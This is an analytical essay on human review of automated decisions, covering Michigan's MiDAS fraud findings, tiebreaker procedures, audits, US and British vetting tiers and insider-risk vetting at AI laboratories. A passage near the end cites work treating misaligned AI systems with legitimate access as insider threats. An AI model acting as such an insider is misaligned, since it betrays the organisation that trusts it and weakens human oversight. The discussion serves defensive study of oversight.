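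The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

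The result depended on whether the AI or the people were more accurate on their own. When the AI was more accurate, involving a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted 73 percent of fake hotel reviews, people spotted 55 percent, and people with the AI's help spotted 69 percent. On photographs of birds, the AI scored 73 percent, people 81 percent, and people with the AI's help 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

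People who are struggling seem to have little idea when to trust an AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI had low confidence, and where a human check should therefore matter most. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

An agency can't easily find out whether its adjudicators are more accurate than its software, because an approved person whose problem is never discovered counts as a success for both.

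### What a person can add

Formulas that beat human experts have usually been fitted to many past cases with known outcomes. Vetting agencies have very few such cases for espionage, and eAdjudication's rules aren't based on outcomes. Research on fitted formulas therefore doesn't show that eAdjudication's rules would beat a good adjudicator at spotting the rare applicant who should be refused.

A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that some judges did better than the algorithm they overruled. These judges seemed to make good use of details from case reports that the algorithm never received, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges had the same reports but tended to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though such an address predicted little. The study covered only 62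 judges, so its findings are tentative, but they suggest that extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which of it matters.

Applicants and employees can also adapt to a fixed test. Some spies planned their activities around the date of their next reinvestigation, and a thief who knows the download limit can stay just under it. A reviewer can ask unexpected questions. That unpredictability is a reason to add a manual check, but it doesn't make interviews accurate, since skilled liars sometimes fool interviewers too.

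The last reply is that people facing a serious accusation have a claim to know what it is and to respond to someone who can change the outcome. In US law, this is part of due process, which the government owes people before it takes away their property. A more accurate score doesn't remove that duty, as Michigan discovered.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraudulent benefit claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. The software compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported, flagged apparent overlaps, and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 to 14 days was found guilty of fraud by default.

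Many people may never have seen the questionnaire. Email alerts did not mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier mail had been returned. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the agency collected it by seizing tax refunds and wages. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", and automation in effect removed that reluctance from the process.

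The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its findings, except those that claimants had already appealed, and published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software decided the case | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software opened the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

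The final figures, 85 percent for software-only cases and 44 percent for cases with some staff involvement, are a better comparison than the 93 percent that press reports often give for the software-only cases. The 93 percent comes from an early stage of the review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). By then the state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) later compared the 93 percent with a rate of about 44 percent for cases with some staff involvement, when the state was only halfway through reviewing those cases.

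The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with human involvement, but the two groups differed in other ways, so human involvement may not account for all of the difference. The reviewers overturned every fraud finding based only on a failure to reply, and most of those probably came from the software-only group. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Cases that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start.

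It is also unclear which cases were decided by software and which by people. By the agency's final count, software alone had decided 64 percent of the reviewed cases, yet the court opinion cites an agency estimate that about 14.8 percent of the findings potentially came from automatic decisions. Staff could also decide a case by following the same if-then rules as the software, which involved little human judgement even though the decision was attributed to a person.

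A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. Even so, the University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud and describes a $20 million settlement.

Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explained why the agency had overturned 6,872 of the investigators' cases. In 72 percent of those, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $2,600 in four weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $200 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those for which she claimed benefits.

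An investigator who looked only at those figures would have thought they clearly showed fraud. To discover the mistake, the investigator had to ask the employer for a weekly breakdown. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The later reviewers corrected these cases because they used different evidence or refused to rely on the averages.

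### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest way to stop the machine's verdict from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

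The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice ended up right | Second person, without the advice, was right |
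|---|---|---|
| **The AI was right** | 34% | 71% |
| **The AI was wrong** | 80% | 47% |

Suppose a person alone is right in 80 percent of cases and an AI in 90 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 72 percent of cases, only the AI is right in 18 percent, and only the person is right in 8 percent. With the rates in the table, the two procedures give:

advice shown to the person: 72 + (0.34 × 18) + (0.80 × 8) ≈ 84.5 percent correct

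separate judgements with a tiebreaker: 72 + (0.71 × 18) + (0.47 × 8) ≈ 88.5 percent correct

The tiebreaker does best overall because the AI is usually right and people are too slow to accept its corrections. But it does worse in the bottom row of the table, which is the row that matters for a reviewer meant to catch the software's misses. Cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people as well, so a second adjudicator may repeat the software's mistake. If the software clears the engineer and the first adjudicator spots her payments to a betting site, a second adjudicator who overlooks them would side with the software and outvote the first.

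An agency that adopted the procedure should therefore change the rule for disagreements so that one adjudicator's objection to a clean result is enough to send the file for fuller examination, and a majority vote cannot cancel it. This would catch more misses but also cause more false alarms.

The procedure is expensive. A second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of the cases, depending on the dataset. An agency would also have to pay the first person to read every file, including the clean ones it bought the software to avoid reading. Second readers would help most if they were the agency's best people. Compared with working with AI advice, the least accurate participants gained 17 points when a top performer broke the ties, but did slightly worse when another weak performer did.

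### Time, evidence and reasons

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have too little time. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors can win when the debtor doesn't respond. Staff check more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) re-examined 188 approved cases and found that 4 percent had a defect that ruled out any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10 percent should have led to a smaller award.

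In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such a serious defect, and the court had not rejected any of them on the requirements the researchers checked. Like the court, a vetting office sees mostly acceptable files and has no opposing party to point out what is wrong.

The researchers then gave 66 law students training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Without AI help, the students rejected eight of the 11 files with a serious defect, but they also wrongly rejected 18 percent of the files that had none. The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the extra time, the checklist, or knowing that researchers were watching. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 cases a year would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about one and a half full-time employees.

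Other students received recommendations from a language model, each linked to quotations and tables in the original documents. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without the tool, and about a quarter faster. They wrongly rejected only 9 percent of the sound files. But they caught nine of the 11 serious defects, just one more than the unaided students, and they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations, making errors that the unaided students had avoided.

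Access to the evidence probably explains part of the gain, though the study had no group that saw recommendations without quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect. When AI highlighted relevant passages in legal complaints, 206 law students worked 30 percent faster with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work.

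For the engineer's file, this suggests marking the line in her bank statement instead of describing it in a summary. The adjudicator would still have to look beyond the marked passages, because the software would not mark payments it had missed. Links to the file also don't help when the file itself is wrong, as in the Michigan cases with averaged wages.

**Requiring examiners to write down their reasons could expose decisions made without evidence.** One Michigan claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in disputed benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The agency notified her that her actions showed she had intentionally misled it, but gave no grounds. An examiner who had to write down the evidence of intent would have had only an unanswered questionnaire to cite.

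This argument draws on one badly run system and doesn't measure how many errors written reasons prevent. Reasons also take time to write, and requiring them only from adjudicators who disagree with the software would discourage disagreement. Whether adjudicators agree or disagree, an agency should ask them for a short statement naming the documents they relied on.

**Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software.** Michigan's staff could make little use of their own judgement when they applied the software's rules by hand. But wide discretion does not guarantee better decisions. The judges in the randomised trial departed from the recommendations 30 percent of the time, with no measurable effect on errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Stevenson and Doleac's finding that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants.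 An agency that lets its reviewers overrule the software should record each override and compare the results where it can.

### Testing the reviewers

Adjudicators rarely learn that they have approved the wrong person, so they have little chance to improve. Participants in most experiments lack this feedback too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the correct answers during the task.

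In experiments with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17). The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the studies varied only feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. If the effect is real, explanations may help mainly when people can find out how often the AI is wrong.

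Planted test cases would give adjudicators this kind of feedback. The agency makes up a file with a known problem, attaches a clean result and slips it in among the real ones. In the earlier example, an adjudicator who read ten files marked clean a day would see about six real problems the machine had missed each year, among some 2,500 files. One planted file a week would add 50 more, raising the rate of problems from one file in 440 to about one in 46. The adjudicator would have a better reason to stay alert and would promptly learn of each planted problem they overlooked.

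The planted problems would also let the agency estimate how often adjudicators catch problems, which it can't do from ordinary cases. If an adjudicator caught 40 of the 50 planted problems, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 percent. Pooling results across an office would narrow that interval. Planted files with false flags could show how often adjudicators make the opposite error and accept an arrest record that belongs to someone else.

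Reading the test files would take only 2 percent of an adjudicator's time, but someone would have to write them convincingly and keep them out of the real records. Adjudicators might learn to recognise the fakes. The files could test only for problems their author had thought of, and a high score on files about gambling debts wouldn't show that an adjudicator could recognise a spy.

### Auditing the approvals nobody read

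These measures don't help when fixed rules approve a file without a reviewer seeing it. An agency can check such approvals by drawing some at random and having a person adjudicate them from scratch. The Pentagon did this with the first version of eAdjudication, periodically auditing a random 1 percent of cases to confirm that the software's results matched human decisions. Youpa and colleagues also recommended regular audits of the newer rules and suggested the samples could be fairly small to limit the cost.

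A small audit can find no errors even when the software has made many. Suppose the software approves 30,000 people and auditors find nothing wrong in a random 300. By the formula used earlier for PERSEREC's tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. As many as 300 of the 30,000 approvals could therefore be wrong.

Starting from the wrong approvals gives the same result. If there are *M* of them and each has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, the chance that the audit includes none is about 0.99^*M*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *M* is 298.

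| Wrong approvals | Chance that a 1% audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 298 | 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

These chances hardly depend on how many people the software approves. A 1 percent audit of the 102,100 eVetting approvals in fiscal 2025 would have covered about 1,000 files, and even if it had found no errors, there could still have been as many as roughly 300 wrong approvals. To lower the limit from 300 to 30 in the example with 30,000 people, the agency would need to audit about 2,850 files, or 9.5 percent.

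A 1 percent audit is very good at detecting a fault that affects many files. If a software update let through 1,000 people who should have gone to a human reviewer, the audit would almost certainly include some of them, as long as it covered the right period. But a handful of dangerous people would probably not be in the sample.

The calculation also holds only if auditors recognise every wrong approval they see. If they recognise only half, each wrong approval has a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, and there could be up to about 600 wrong approvals even if the audit finds none. The auditors should not know that the software approved the file, since knowing this could influence them as it does other reviewers. Including a few files with known errors in the sample would show how much they miss.

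For some of the sample, an agency could also repeat the original checks, by ringing the police force that never answered or interviewing a former colleague. This takes far more work than rereading a file, but it could reveal problems that neither the software nor the first investigators found. Adjudicating 1 percent of the approved files takes roughly 1 percent of the labour that automation saved, which leaves labour for some new investigations. The agency could also sample sensitive positions more heavily than others.

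### When the law requires a reviewer

After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan passed a law that bars the agency from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The law ends the worst practice, but investigators had taken part in many of the cases whose findings the agency later reversed. The value of this check depends on whether the person verifying a case has the time, the evidence and the freedom to disagree.

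In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, argues more broadly that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them, so requiring oversight can make a bad system look legitimate. An agency can point to the human reviewer when critics complain about the software, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review.

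One reply to Green is that weak oversight may still be better than none, and Michigan's figures are compatible with that. His argument is strongest where an agency would have rejected the software as too unreliable without the promise of a reviewer. In that case, the fair comparison is between using the software with weak oversight and not using it at all.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system. High-risk systems include many tools for recruiting and evaluating workers. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as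 December 2027.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European bank's software for screening job applicants could fall under Article 14, but a system a government uses only for security clearances would not.

Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers have to catch. A bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button without learning whether they notice wrong results. Planted files and audits could supply the evidence Green wants. Security agencies could run such tests too, but they might refuse to publish the results, because an insider could use a catch rate broken down by type of problem to learn which problems reviewers tend to miss.

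## Scaling manual review to the harm a person could do

Manually reviewing every file in full would use up the labour that automation saves, so an organisation has to choose which files to review this way. Governments choose mainly by the harm a person could do in the job. They group positions into risk tiers by potential harm, and the tier determines how deeply they vet the people in those positions.

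### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose software has cleared the engineer, and her employer is deciding whether someone should also read her file. Let *m* be the chance that a cleared case has a problem, *r* the chance that a reviewer finds it, and *L* the loss the employer can expect if nobody finds it. On average, the review prevents a loss of *r* × *m* × *L*.

The review costs *c* in the reviewer's time. There is also a chance *f* that the reviewer wrongly refuses someone who should have been approved, which does harm *H*. The review is worth doing when:

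*r* × *m* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *H*

Suppose one cleared case in 1,000 hides a problem and reviewers find half of these problems. Each review costs $500, and two in 1,000 end in a wrongful refusal that does $100,000 of harm. The expected cost of a review is then $500 + 0.002 × $100,000, or $700. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.001 × *L*, where *L* is the harm the person could do, so the review is worthwhile when *L* is more than $1.4 million. On these invented numbers, an employer should review someone who could leak a weapon design but not someone who could only steal a few laptops.

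The threshold depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they mostly defer to the software and find only 5 percent of hidden problems, the threshold rises tenfold to $14 million. It also rises when problems are rarer. At Lang's rate for convicted spies, about one in 100,000, a review aimed only at spies would be worth its cost only if the person could do more than $140 million in harm.

The same reasoning can determine how thorough a review should be. Suppose an interview costs another $5,000 and raises the share of problems found from 50 to 60 percent, without changing the number of wrongful refusals. The interview is worth its cost when *L* is more than 5,000 / (0.1 × 0.001), or $50 million. Each further step tends to cost more and find fewer additional problems, so several tiers make more sense than a single cut-off.

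*L* is the hardest number to estimate. It is an expected loss, not the worst case, because most people with a hidden gambling debt never sell a secret. Some losses, such as the death of an informant, have no agreed price. An organisation can still rank its positions by potential harm, which is enough to assign tiers.

At the top of the ranking, money is no longer the main limit on what review can achieve. If a hidden problem would cost $1 billion, the formula would justify spending almost $500,000 on reviewing one person, but no amount of spending would let reviewers find every problem. The organisation may then gain more by reducing *L*, for example by making sure that nobody can take the most damaging actions alone.

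### Risk tiers in the United States and Britain

US agencies assign each position a risk level and a sensitivity level, according to *Personnel Vetting Basics*. The risk level reflects how much an abuse of the job could damage public trust in the government. The sensitivity level reflects the possible damage to national security, which ranges from "significant or serious" to "inestimable". Together, the two levels determine the tier of the investigation. The government is now reducing its five tiers to three.

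| Positions | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no national security role | 1 | Low |
| Moderate-risk public trust | 2 | Moderate |
| Secret and Confidential clearances | 3 | Moderate |
| High-risk public trust | 4 | High |
| Top Secret clearances and the most sensitive programmes | 5 | High |

This is the government's second attempt at a three-tier system. According to ClearanceJobs, a 2008 plan would have cut 15 types of initial investigation to three, but agencies never implemented it, and officials approved the five-tier system in 2012. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* dates the new investigative standards to May 2022. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to use them, and the Performance Accountability Council expects every investigating agency to offer the new investigations by the end of fiscal 2027.

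Fewer tiers make it easier for people to move between agencies. But each tier then covers a wider range of potential harm, so a single minimum standard is more likely to be too shallow for some positions or needlessly deep for others.

People do more of the work in the higher tiers. Fixed rules can approve clean cases in Tiers 1 to 3, so a person might never read those files. In Tier 2, investigators interview the applicant only if the paperwork raises certain flags, according to DCSA's *Case Types & Forms*. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators interview the applicant and people who know her, and a human adjudicator decides.

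Under the five-tier standards that OPM began introducing in fiscal 2015, investigators can expand an investigation in any tier if a concern comes up. This lets agencies spend more time on difficult cases, even for low-risk jobs, but it doesn't help when the initial checks miss a concern.

**Preliminary approvals weaken the link between the harm a person could do and the depth of their review.** Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues write in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that these approvals are based on little more than the questionnaire and a few record checks, though the agency can withdraw them at any time.

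In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, preliminary decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 days for high-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The latest complete figures for the whole process, which exclude the slowest tenth of cases, are 85 days for moderate-risk positions and 148 for high-risk ones. A person in a high-risk job could therefore work for about four months on the basis of a few record checks.

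Whether this is acceptable depends on how quickly the person could do harm. An official who might slowly steer contracts to a friend can do only limited damage in four months, but someone with access to a valuable file can copy it on the first day. For jobs where harm could be that quick, the agency should withhold the most damaging access until the investigation ends, even if the person starts other work earlier.

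The tier also affects vetting after approval. The number and type of continuous vetting checks depend on the position's risk, according to Walsh and colleagues.

Britain also varies the interval between reviews by clearance level. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin writes that a Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years. The highest level, Developed Vetting, can go seven years without one. Backlogs often make both intervals longer. Martin wants continuous evaluation throughout a person's employment but describes it as "largely aspirational".

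A three-year difference is small for levels that protect very different secrets. Martin argues that colleagues and managers are often the best detectors of insider risk between reviews, and sometimes the only ones.

### Five levels for AI laboratories

AI laboratories now face a similar problem with far less legal authority. Their most valuable assets include model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's weights may be worth billions of dollars and warns that one insider could remove years of research in minutes.

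The most detailed proposal for vetting the people who could do this is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The standard describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

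The standard gives every position a sensitivity level, or SenL, based on access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SenL-1 and SenL-2** | Detailed disclosure form | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| **SenL-3** | Detailed disclosure form | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
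| **SenL-4** | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | More intensive again | Acknowledgement of two-person approval, notice of travel |
| **SenL-5** | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for people in charge of weights, restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. Laboratories would check the answers against sources a private company can lawfully use. They would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a role with a higher SenL or monitoring raises a concern.

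Some of these requirements vary less than the potential harm does. Everyone fills in the long form, including staff with only ordinary corporate access, and people at the top level are screened only about 40 percent more often than those at the bottom. By the formula above, the form may cost more than it saves for a job that can do little damage. One argument for requiring it from everyone is that a laboratory would already have a basic record when someone later moved into a sensitive role.

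The levels differ most in their interviews, monitoring and limits on acting alone. Only people at SenL-5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Critical operations on protected models would need two approvals, and for operations on weights, at least one would have to come from someone at SenL-5. The laboratory could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither approver could use it alone.

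If one person in 1,000 is an undetected threat, the chance that two approvers are both threats is one in a million, assuming the two cases are independent. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because a thief could recruit or deceive the second person, or the second person could approve requests without checking them. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, so a second approver needs a specific job, such as comparing the request with a written plan. Rotating the approvers would also make collusion harder.

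**The task force doubts that a private company can vet people well enough.** Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance programme, but they call private vetting "inherently limited". A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. The standard leaves open whether laboratories will need classified contracts, government information or new laws, and how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent degree.

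The standard gives clearer instructions for reviewing suspicious data than for reviewing people. When software flags outside data as possibly malicious, a human must review either all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to test the detector, and riskier data gets closer attention. The standard's personnel controls contain no similar rule for automated flags on staff. They allow a laboratory to suspend someone's access when risk indicators emerge, and leave the thresholds to a separate framework. It would be sensible to add a similar rule for people, but with a human reviewing every flag that could lead to someone losing access, as well as a sample of the people the software never flagged.

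### Government help and its limits

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security. Adapting government background checks for staff at AI laboratories came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group, but it suggests the experts saw vetting as a fairly cheap improvement rather than the main defence.

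They argue that ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment, can't reveal financial pressure or ties to foreign intelligence. The government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or offer selected parts of an investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without a clearance. Laboratories would update their checks periodically and whenever a person's access changed significantly.

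Their examples support different remedies. North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A laboratory might stop them by verifying each applicant's identity, which is cheap enough to do for every position. Gekker and colleagues also cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, but they don't show that deeper vetting before he was hired would have revealed a problem. Since most known insiders turn to wrongdoing only after they join, later checks and limits on copying files may matter more.

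The proposal calls for continuous monitoring and social media checks, which would be hard to do across a whole workforce without software. But it doesn't discuss automated assessment or how a laboratory would find the software's mistakes. Gekker and colleagues do warn that excessive restrictions could slow research, put off talented people and make a project depend too heavily on the few allowed to work on it.

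The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, by early October 2026. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't require any company to accept this help. It also doesn't specify what checks the government would run or who would make the final decision.

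Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a way to use it. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor companies therefore write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. A laboratory could do the same, with three depths of vetting:

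- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also face questions about their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4.

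The proposal starts with what a person can access, as the formula implies it should. It also places fewer demands on ordinary staff than the SL5 standard does. But it focuses on foreign employees, while *L* depends on access, not nationality. An American who could copy the weights should get the same scrutiny as a foreign colleague who could.

State law limits how far an employer can investigate someone. Many leading laboratories are headquartered in California, where an employer that buys an investigative report on a person must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Thiergart and colleagues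 also question whether laboratories could carry out their monitoring under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

A recommendation without the evidence behind it would recreate the problem with automated verdicts, because the laboratory's reviewer would have no good reason to disagree. If the government's software had matched the engineer to a stranger's record, neither she nor her employer could point out the mistake. California's right to a copy exists partly to catch such errors. If the law removes that right for some jobs, an official who can read the full file should at least confirm that the records belong to the person and, where possible, give them an unclassified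 account of the concern.

Some security specialists would extend personnel security to AI systems. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also fits an AI system with legitimate access to an organisation's assets. They would judge the trustworthiness of such a system as they would a person's, by its benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They would also classify human and AI insiders on the same scales, including how deliberate and covert their actions are, how far an outsider directs them, when the problem began and how much access they have. Martin and Mercer admit that "benign intentions" is a less clear idea for software, and an AI system has no debts or old colleagues to investigate. Access is the easiest criterion to apply to AI, since an organisation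 can limit what a system can reach and scale human oversight to the damage it could do, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as insider threats, but leave specific defences to later versions of their standard.

### Positions in the wrong tier

A tier system works only if each position is in the right tier. US agencies also use software to assign positions to tiers. A hiring manager fills in the Position Designation Tool, and the human resources office validates the result, according to the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*.

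National Background Investigation Services' *Position Designation Tool (PDT) User Guide* (2020) describes how a manager uses the tool to find a job's tier. The manager selects the job's national security duties and rates the damage that each could do. If any rating is "exceptionally grave" or "inestimable", the tool immediately assigns Tier 5. Otherwise, the manager does the same for duties that affect public trust, and the tool adjusts the score for the programme's reach and the level of supervision before assigning a tier.

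If the manager ticks nothing on the first page, the tool selects "No National Security Duties". It has a similar default for public trust. A manager who overlooks a duty will therefore tend to rate the position too low, and the applicant will get a shallower investigation. A safer design would make the manager select "none" and give a reason.

OPM's *Position Designation Tool* warns that wrong choices early in the process affect the accuracy of the final result. OPM's training slides, *Position Designation Overview* (2023), list "Why am I getting the wrong designation?" as a common question. The slides give the example of a mail clerk who regularly handles personal data. A manager who went by the harmless-sounding job title might forget the data.

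Deeper review in the top tier can't correct this kind of mistake. Suppose an agency has 500 high-risk positions and the tool puts ten of them in a low tier. Even a perfect review of the people in the other 490 would miss these ten. But checking a designation takes much less work than investigating a person, because a reviewer only has to compare the tool's answers with the job's duties and computer permissions. One check can also cover everyone with the same job description.

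Managers have an incentive to choose a low tier because a lighter investigation lets them fill the job sooner. A federal rule, *Designation of National Security Positions in the Competitive Service, and Related Matters*, calls properly matched investigations "essential investments" because of the risk of placing positions in too low a tier, while recognising the need to control costs. Whoever checks designations should therefore not be under pressure to fill the vacancy.

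Using a person's own risk score to decide how closely to review them would be worse, because people wrongly scored as low risk would get the least review and reviewers would be less likely to catch the error. A high score can be a reason to add a review, but a low score should never remove one that the person's access requires.

### Access that outgrows its tier

Even a correct tier can become outdated. Suppose the engineer joins an AI laboratory to build internal tools, a job at SenL-2. A year later, she gets access to the system that stores the model weights so that she can help fix an urgent fault, and nobody removes that access afterwards. Her title and level are the same, but the damage she could do may have risen from thousands of dollars to billions.

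Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. Some do this deliberately. Others are helpful employees who collect permissions over the years, and an outsider who later recruits or blackmails one of them gains all that access. Jack Teixeira already held a Top Secret clearance, so a higher tier would not have stopped him from reading intelligence he did not need for his job.

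Older rules at the Department of the Interior covered formal changes to a position. If a position's risk level rose, the person holding it could stay, but the bureau had to start the new investigation within 14 working days. The rules also banned bureaus from giving a position a low level and raising it later to get around the investigation. They let people use the greater access before being vetted for it, which is reasonable if the most dangerous duties can wait until the investigation is done, but much less so otherwise.

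The SL5 standard would have laboratories review each position's level every year and after significant changes to its duties or access, and rescreen people when they move to a higher-level role. The engineer's extra permissions could still go unnoticed for months if nobody recorded her emergency work as a change. A laboratory could prevent most such cases by having the access system check a person's level before it grants a permission. In an emergency, the laboratory could grant access that expires after a day, with a fully vetted colleague present. Comparing everyone's actual permissions with their level once a month would find exceptions that the earlier checks missed.

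Software is well suited to this comparison because the records usually contain the correct answer, such as whether the engineer's account can open the weights. A manager should then decide whether to remove her access or vet her for it.

### Why the lowest tiers still need some review

The low tiers get the least attention after hiring. DCSA lists no reinvestigation requirement for Tier 1, and the Performance Accountability Council doesn't plan to offer continuous vetting to low-risk staff until September 2027. Until then, a low-risk employee could go an entire career with only the original check, unless they change jobs or someone reports a problem.

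Leaving them out saves money on average if the share of hidden problems stays at one in 1,000. With the illustrative numbers above and a possible loss of $1 million, a review would then cost $700 and prevent an average loss of $500. But the share might rise once everyone knows that nobody checks, because someone planning a theft might look for the least guarded job that leads to the target. If it doubled to one in 500, a review would prevent an average loss of $1,000 and would be worth doing.

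Some low-tier staff can also cause more harm than their access suggests. A receptionist might let a stranger into a building, and a cleaner might be alone in an office at night. Many small losses can add up too.

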